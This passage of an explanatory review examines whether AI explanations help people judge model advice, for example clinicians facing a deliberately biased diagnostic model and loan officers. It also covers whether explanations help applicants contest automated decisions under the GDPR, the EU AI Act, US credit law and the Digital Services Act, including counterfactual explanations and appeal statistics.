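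The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people rely more on the AI and decide less accurately, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the conditions. People followed the AI more often when they saw explanations than when they saw only its prediction, though the increase was significant only for the neutral explanations. Readers may have found the extreme versions unconvincing, and people who saw them also took longer to decide.

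Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. This would explain why following a fairly accurate AI more often did not improve accuracy. They had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, but it fits the pattern in the used-car experiment.

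The AI was outperformed by 30% of participants who saw only its predictions and 31% of those who also saw neutral explanations, compared with 23% and 24% in the two persuasive conditions. These differences could be due to chance. Newer models than GPT-4o were available by the time the experiment ended. Marusich and colleagues compared explanations from some of them and expect similar results, but they did not test those explanations on people.

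### A biased model in a medical test

If explanations help people catch errors, people should easily notice when a model is wrong for an obvious and irrelevant reason. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states, in a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The clinicians were given vignettes, which are descriptions of patients used in place of live cases, and had to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail.

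Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models with a deliberate bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps on the chest X-ray. For the biased models, the heatmaps could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis, a clue that something was wrong.

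| AI help | Change in accuracy from 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps appear to have recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased advice. But the interval for this improvement ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may have had no effect or even done slight harm. Even at the top of that interval, about four of the 11 points would still have been lost.

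One possible reason is that about two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. A heatmap over the wrong part of an X-ray is useful only to someone who suspects it might reveal a fault. The result also depends on the kind of explanation. A sentence stating that the model had relied on the patient's age would have been much harder to miss, but a developer would first need a reliable way to detect this.

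### Evidence instead of explanations

An explanation describes how a system reached its answer. Evidence is information about the case itself, such as the payment records behind an entry for arrears. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied how people use both when checking factual claims.

The study's 208 participants each saw eight claims, with an AI system's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. They could open two documents on which the verdict was based. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, a second received an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third received neither. Participants then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

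Most of them named the documents as the most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and whether or not they had an explanation. People who had explanations used the documents less often, but turned to them when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and rely less on the documents. If the same happens in a bank, officers who trust the model too much may be the least likely to open the payment records.

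The experiment shows what people valued, but not how much the documents improved their decisions, because every participant could open them. In an early trial, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true, and some concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the task, asking people whether to use the AI's verdict and limiting them to five minutes per claim. The early trial suggests that when evidence is short and easy to reach, people may feel little need for the AI's explanation.

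People are less likely to read evidence when they have to open a link to see it. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a language model's answers came with links to sources. The links reduced over-reliance on the answers, but people opened one only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren and colleagues suspect that the reputation of the sources explains much of this effect. If so, a link to a respected website could reassure people even if the page did not support the answer.

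### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. In 2024 Fok and Weld argued that an explanation is useful only if it helps a person verify the AI's answer. For example, finding a route through a maze can take a long time, but anyone can quickly check a proposed route by following the line. Most explanations instead describe which inputs most influenced the model's answer, and the user still has to solve the problem to know whether that answer is right.

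This would account for the used-car experiment. Mishra and colleagues note that their explanations described how the AI had reached its advice but gave participants no further evidence about the car. They also cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which seeing how a model worked could make people less likely to notice its large errors. Participants may have concentrated on the model's reasoning and paid less attention to the case.

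Whether people can use an explanation to verify a model's answer depends on the question. If a lender's software refuses an applicant because of "recorded arrears and no guarantor", the officer can check both facts against the applicant's papers and might find a clerk's mistake. But she can't use the explanation to verify that the applicant would have failed to repay, because that lies in the future. Predictions of income or exam results are similarly hard to verify, because the information participants receive doesn't include the right answer.

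Guo and colleagues reject verification as a general requirement. In their decision-theoretic account, an explanation is valuable if it leads to better decisions, whether or not it confirms the answer. For example, if the officer reads a notice that a model is often wrong about self-employed people, she still doesn't know whether its advice on one self-employed applicant is right. But she may give more weight to what she knows about the applicant's business, and so decide better.

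Guo and colleagues also propose measuring how much room there is for an explanation to help before anyone tests it. In simplified notation, the two main quantities are

$$\text{room for help}=R_X-R_A,\qquad \text{actual gain}=B_{\text{with}}-B_{\text{without}}$$

*R<sub>X</sub>* is the best average score an ideal decision-maker could reach with all the information about each case. *R<sub>A</sub>* is the best average score it could reach if it saw only the decisions people make without the explanation. The two *B* values are real people's average scores with and without the explanation. If *R<sub>X</sub>* is 95%, *R<sub>A</sub>* is 86%, and an explanation raises real people's accuracy from 86% to 89%, the gain is three points out of a possible nine.

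They applied this approach to two earlier experiments. In one, participants had to recognise deceptive hotel reviews, and in the other, participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 points (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
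| Deceptive hotel reviews | Randomly highlighted words | +7 points (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 point |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 points |

People were poor at recognising deception on their own. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the value available in the text, so help could have improved them a lot. Most readers can already tell whether a review is positive, and the explanations added little to what they had worked out themselves. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before the experiment. This is plausible, but they analysed finished experiments, and a prediction made in advance would be stronger evidence.

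The random highlights are a problem for both accounts. They contained no information about the review and couldn't help anyone verify an answer, yet accuracy rose by seven points. The interval for this gain overlaps with the one for LIME, so it isn't clear that highlighting the right words was much better than highlighting random ones. Perhaps the highlights made the AI look more credible, so people followed it more often, which would have helped if the AI was more accurate than they were. The decision-theoretic method can measure such a gain, but it doesn't by itself explain the cause.

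In a further test, Guo and colleagues examined whether showing latents from sparse autoencoders helps decision-makers judge if a model had learned from toxic comments. They used a language model to simulate the decision-makers instead of testing people. The three most important latents contained almost all the information needed, but showing them raised accuracy by only two points, and showing five raised it by four. The result still illustrates that an explanation can contain the answer without the reader finding it.

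### Where explanations have helped

Explanations are most likely to help when people find a task hard and checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with AI help. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the mazes were hard and the explanation made a wrong route easy to spot. Explanations made no such difference on easy mazes. DARPA's earlier user studies had similar results.

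Explanations may also help with practical skills. Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that explanations improved people's decisions in a mushroom-picking experiment at a public art festival. A person who sees which features the AI used to identify a mushroom can look for them in the picture, whereas a loan officer who reads that a borrower is risky cannot yet check whether the borrower will make next year's payments.

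Information about reliability also seems to help more than a general account of the model's reasoning. In an earlier experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. Mishra and colleagues mention another experiment in which contradictions within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. But in a study by Lu and colleagues, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right.

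The user's knowledge also matters. In the used-car experiment, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. But studies of medical imaging have found that more detailed AI output helped less experienced people most. Both findings can hold because experts may need less help and be better at recognising a bad recommendation. A lender that tests an explanation only on its most experienced officers could therefore underestimate its value to new staff.

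Showing people the AI's advice only after they have made their own decision can also reduce over-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this kind of design, called cognitive forcing, did so but demanded more effort. A lender could ask its officers to record a decision on each file before they see the model's advice. It could then identify the cases in which officers changed their minds and, at least for the loans it approved, later compare the right changes with the wrong ones.

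## Do explanations help people contest decisions?

A loan officer can overrule a model, but a refused applicant has to persuade someone else to do it. To argue that the decision was wrong, she first needs to know what it was based on, and the law gives her some rights to find out.

### What a company must explain

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by giving the customer neither "meaningful information about the logic involved" nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The court that had to enforce this ruling was unsure what the company should disclose, so it asked the EU's highest court.

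In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how (summarised in *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). A plausible story about the decision would therefore not be enough.

A formula is not enough either, because it isn't concise and intelligible enough. The rule in the loan example fits in one line, but a lender that uses 500 decision trees could send an applicant all of them without helping her understand the decision. The judges suggested it could be appropriate to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

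Companies often reply that their models are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she can see. She may still receive less than she asked for, but national law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

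These rules apply to solely automated decisions. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The rules may not cover an applicant whose file a loan officer has actually assessed.

### A new right with an unclear starting date

The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. Under Article 86 (reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*), a person can ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A loan officer's refusal based on a model's output would qualify.

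The consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86 of the AI Act, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations the article requires must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The article doesn't mention challenges, but a recital in the Act's non-binding introduction describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights.

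It is unclear when people can start to use Article 86. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but it delays only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 should cover it, and the right already applies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms both dates but doesn't discuss Article 86.

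A lender could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply, because it covers only high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them. It could also argue that its system is exempt, because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the postponed date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that keeps its old loan model might therefore avoid Article 86 even after December 2027. Until courts settle these points, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

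### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give applicants the specific reasons for refusing them credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't just say that an applicant scored too low or failed its internal standards.

The reasons lenders give can still be very short. The official commentary on the Act's main regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it doesn't require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender could write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's time at her address was too short.

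Under the commentary, lenders can also choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. This is a simple form of feature attribution, and the reasons can depend on which group the lender uses.

These duties still applied in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, so only Congress can remove it. Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, may be more useful for contesting a refusal. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes in it.

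### The smallest change that reverses a decision

The EU judges' suggestion about changes in a person's data resembles a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these explanations in 2017, partly to help people contest decisions without having to understand the model. To find one, software looks for an altered input *x′* that solves

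$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the person's real data and *y′* is the output she wants. The first term penalises altered inputs that don't produce that output. The second, *d*, is the distance between the altered data and the real data. In practice, the software increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to *y′*.

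For the refused loan applicant, *y′* is 1, which means approval. We can measure distance by the number of facts reversed and set λ to 10.

| Change to her file | Output | First term | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Remove the arrears | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Add a guarantor | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Remove the arrears and add a guarantor | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the steady income | 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 |

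The other three possible files also lack a steady income and have even higher totals. If λ were only 0.5, the unchanged file would have the lowest total, and it would explain nothing.

The formula ranks two changes joint first. Developers can break the tie through how they define distance. Wachter and colleagues divided each change by how much the feature typically varies, so that differences in units, such as euros and years, don't determine the result. Developers can also exclude features nobody can change, such as age.

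Counterfactual software can also be unstable. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a widely used tool, five out of five for including only features that influence the output, but one out of five for stability. Two similar applicants may therefore get quite different advice. These scores are expert judgements rather than measurements, and the researchers made them by revising estimates from ChatGPT.

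### A guarantor or a correction?

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. This explanation offers her recourse, which is useful if her arrears are real. She can ask a relative to guarantee the loan and apply again, although the lender may have changed its model by then.

Now suppose a clerk recorded someone else's missed payments in her file. The advice to find a guarantor would still get her the loan, but a relative would take on a risk because of the clerk's mistake. The false record would also stay in her file and could count against her the next time she applies. She needs to contest the refusal, but the advice gives her no reason to suspect that she can.

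The other counterfactual, "without the recorded arrears, you would have been approved", would alert her to the mistake at once. Both statements are true and equally short, so whether she discovers the mistake could depend on how the software chooses between them, or on which one the lender prefers to send. A lender that wants its decisions to be contestable should give her both.

### Why a strange explanation doesn't prove a wrong decision

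Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations are a weak basis for overturning a decision even when they look suspicious. They add two weaker claims to their normative and epistemic standards. The table lists all four, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | What the applicant establishes |
|---|---|
| Normatively contestable | She would have repaid the loan |
| Epistemically contestable | Given her true features, her chance of repaying is above the lender's own minimum |
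| Somewhere contestable | The lender's model makes a wrong decision on some file similar to hers |
| Somewhere inaccurate | The model's estimated probability is wrong for some file similar to hers |

Only the first two concern her own case. Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, so the last two are compatible with a correct refusal.

People usually judge an explanation by comparing it with a rule of thumb. They may expect similar applicants to get the same decision, which a counterfactual can contradict. They may expect a higher income never to hurt an application, which LIME can contradict by giving income a negative weight. Or they may think certain facts should be enough for approval, while an anchor shows that other facts are enough for the model to refuse.

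Using a standard set of German credit records, Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME gave the size of the loan a positive weight. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get, so something is wrong with the model. But the explanation doesn't show which decision is the mistake, and perhaps the model should have refused both loans.

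This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked the refusal with the closest counterfactual from all the refusals. Their tree was also less accurate than a model that always predicted "good credit", with 68% of test cases correct compared with about 70%.

They also prove the general point with an artificial example. Each applicant has a single score between 0 and 1, equal to her true probability of repaying. The lender wants to approve anyone whose probability is above 0.5. Its model is badly wrong, because its estimate is double the score below 0.5 and falls as the score rises above 0.5.

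| Applicant's score | True probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | **Approve** |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.98 | Refuse | **Approve** |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.90 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |

The applicant with a score of 0.20 can point out that an almost identical applicant with a score of 0.26 gets a loan. She has found a real error, which is that the other applicant was approved.

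At 0.60, LIME would indicate that a higher score lowers the estimate when it actually raises it, yet the decision is correct. At 0.55, an anchor would give the rule that everyone between 0.25 and 0.75 is approved. That range includes applicants who should be refused, such as the one with 0.49, but approving the applicant with 0.55 is still correct. Nobody would contest an approval, but swapping approval and refusal gives matching examples in which the lender correctly refuses someone.

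The rule of thumb is correct in each case, but real rules of thumb are often wrong. A very high income might go with unstable self-employment, and a lender can have good reason to treat a 17-year-old differently from an 18-year-old. If the rule of thumb is wrong, an explanation that conflicts with it isn't evidence of an error.

### Evidence that could reverse a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence about the applicant's own case: equally good models that make different predictions about her, wrong data in her file, and relevant facts that the model did not use. They judge each kind by the lender's own standards because they think most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court.

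A lender makes some arbitrary choices when it trains a model, such as the random numbers it starts with. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but reach different decisions about the same applicant. Suppose that of 100 such models, 70 would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. Whichever decision is correct, a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her.

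In 2020 Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied models that predict whether people will commit another crime. They found that, among models whose accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of people.

However, the proof doesn't by itself establish that the applicant should get the loan. The 30% is the chance of error before the lender picks a model, not the chance that a refusal already made is wrong, and the lender can reply that 70 of its 100 best models agree with the refusal. The disagreement among the models is still a good reason to have someone review her file. Even if all the models agreed, the refusal could be wrong, because models trained on the same data can share a mistake.

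A lender could make its decisions look more certain by training fewer models. With two models instead of 100, the same calculation would give 21% on average instead of 30%.

**Wrong data** is the strongest of the three. The applicant needs to prove that her file is wrong and show that the model would approve her with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the model is right when its data are right, and a lender that uses the model can hardly deny this. They recommend telling people what data the lender used and letting them run the model on a limited number of alternatives. The applicant with false arrears would need only one run.

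There is good evidence that correcting records can help borrowers. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission reported on a study in which 1,001 people checked their credit reports with expert help. About one in five got a report corrected after disputing an error. For about one in twenty, the correction raised their credit score enough that they could expect better loan terms. These people needed access to their records and help checking them, not an explanation of how a credit model works.

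A model uses a fixed list of features, which may leave out important evidence. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she could produce her drafts and handwritten notes. A loan applicant might show that she missed payments only while she was in hospital and has since repaid everything.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that basing decisions on more evidence does not increase the average number of mistakes, provided that the models make the best possible use of it. As stated, the theorem holds only if the lender approves everyone whose probability of repaying is above 50%. With a stricter threshold, more evidence can increase the number of mistakes.

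Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose probability of repaying is above 90%, and 100 applicants have identical files. Of these, 94 would repay, so the lender approves all 100, including six who won't repay. Extra documents then split the applicants into two groups of 50. Everyone in the first group would repay, but only 44 people in the second would. The second group's probability of repaying is therefore 88%, so the lender refuses all 50, including the 44 who would have repaid.

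The idea behind the theorem still holds if we weight mistakes by how bad the lender considers them, instead of just counting them. A 90% threshold makes sense for a lender that considers one default as bad as nine wrongful refusals. With that weighting, more evidence reduces the lender's total from 54 to 44. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims, even though it doesn't always make decisions more accurate for applicants.

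The lender has no model that can process a hospital letter, so an employee has to decide how much weight to give it. The employee also has to allow for applicants submitting only evidence that helps them. Overlooked evidence is therefore valuable, but its effect on the decision is hard to predict. Even excellent evidence can't prove that someone will repay.

### Do people already have a right to this evidence?

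According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably gives people access to all three kinds of evidence. Its right to express one's point of view could cover extra documents. Its recitals call for companies to correct inaccurate data and minimise errors, which could support access to the file and to information about disagreement between models.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports part of this argument. A company must explain which data it used, and the judges thought it might be appropriate to explain how different data would have changed the result, which is close to letting an applicant try out corrected values. The Court's summary doesn't cover training other models for comparison, and a lender would probably object to the expense. Freiesleben and colleagues recognise these costs but question whether a lender that can't support an appeal should automate the decision.

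### How explanations can still help

Many legal scholars and computer scientists think explanations can help people appeal decisions. Selbst and Barocas made the most detailed case in 2018, arguing that people can compare an explanation with their intuitions about what is reasonable and so notice when a model relies on something it shouldn't. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such comparisons can reveal faults but deny that they justify reversing a particular decision.

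The two sides partly disagree about what counts as contesting. For Huang and Grote, an explanation helps if its evidence gets a person to review the case. The German applicant who could have had a larger loan but not a smaller one has an excellent reason to ask for a review, even if the reviewer ends up refusing both.

Explanations can also contribute directly to a reversal. The applicant with false arrears needs bank statements to prove that her file is wrong, because the explanation can't establish that. She must also show that the mistake changed the decision. The counterfactual "without the recorded arrears, you would have been approved" shows this, just as running the model on the corrected file would. The explanation also tells her which record to check.

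Discrimination is another case where an explanation may be strong evidence. If a counterfactual shows that a lender would have approved a woman had she been a man, she doesn't need to prove that she would have repaid, because the use of her sex may itself be unlawful. Freiesleben and colleagues set such cases aside because they consider only whether a decision meets the lender's own standards. Their conclusion that explanations alone can't justify reversal therefore doesn't apply to every ground for appeal. Most discrimination is harder to detect, though, because a counterfactual about sex shows no effect if the model relies on a proxy for it.

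All of this assumes that the explanation is faithful to the model and that the lender chooses it fairly. An applicant has little chance of checking either, and the lender may prefer an explanation that gives her nothing to dispute.

### Explanations, appeals and perceived fairness

Most experiments in this area measure whether people consider a decision fair. In 2023 Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about hypothetical loan decisions. Participants who received explanations rated the information as fairer, and those who could contest the decision rated the procedure as fairer. Human oversight made no detectable difference. Some participants' comments suggested that more information could be overwhelming.

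In a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios compared several kinds of appeal with having no appeal. None of them made participants see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. In their written appeals, many participants objected to the automation itself or to the platform's inconsistency, objections that a better explanation of one decision would not resolve.

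The two experiments' results may differ because people expect different things from a lender and a social network. Both experiments measured how people felt about a decision, but neither tested whether an explanation helped them get a wrong decision reversed. These outcomes could even conflict, since an applicant has less reason to appeal if an explanation makes a mistaken refusal seem fair.

The discussion site Reddit provides better evidence about behaviour. In 2019 Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts and found that users were less likely to have later posts removed if they had received an explanation for an earlier removal. The researchers didn't assign explanations at random, so the communities that gave them may have differed in other ways. If the explanations caused the improvement, they provided recourse by helping people follow the rules next time, which would be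 useful even if every removal had been correct.

None of these three studies tested contestability directly, by comparing how often people with and without an explanation got a wrong decision reversed.

### Fifty million reversals

People win appeals in large numbers. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give users a free way to complain about moderation decisions, and forbids platforms from leaving complaints entirely to software. In early 2026 the European Commission reported that users had challenged about 165 million decisions in two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

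People are more likely to appeal when they think they can win, so it doesn't follow that 30% of all moderation decisions were wrong. Only a small minority of decisions led to a complaint. Eight platforms filed 1.58 billion statements of reasons between March and October 2024, nearly ten times the number of complaints that all platforms received in two years.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent body outside the courts. In the first half of 2025, according to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings are not binding, so the platform may not have restored the post or account even when its decision was overturned. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, rules for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the content. If the 52%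 includes default rulings, some users won without anyone judging whether the platform had been right.

These figures don't show whether the explanations users received contributed to the reversals. The same law introduced both the statements of reasons and the new rules on complaints, so a simple comparison of appeals before and after it can't separate their effects. The public database records why a platform restricted something but not whether it later reversed the decision, and the complaint totals don't show what reason each user had read. Researchers therefore can't check whether people given specific reasons win more often than people given vague ones.

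Appeals could plausibly succeed for other reasons. A moderator who looks at a post for the first time may immediately see that the software misread a joke. A user may supply context that the platform didn't have, the kind of overlooked evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues describe. Neither requires the user to have received a good explanation. Most of the statements in Brandes's small sample never explained why the content broke the rule, so many users may well have won their appeals without knowing what they had supposedly done wrong.

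Platforms could test whether more specific explanations help users win the appeals they ought to win. They already send a statement of reasons with every restriction, so they could give some users, chosen at random, a more specific one. Independent reviewers would then judge a sample of the decisions without knowing which statement each user had received.
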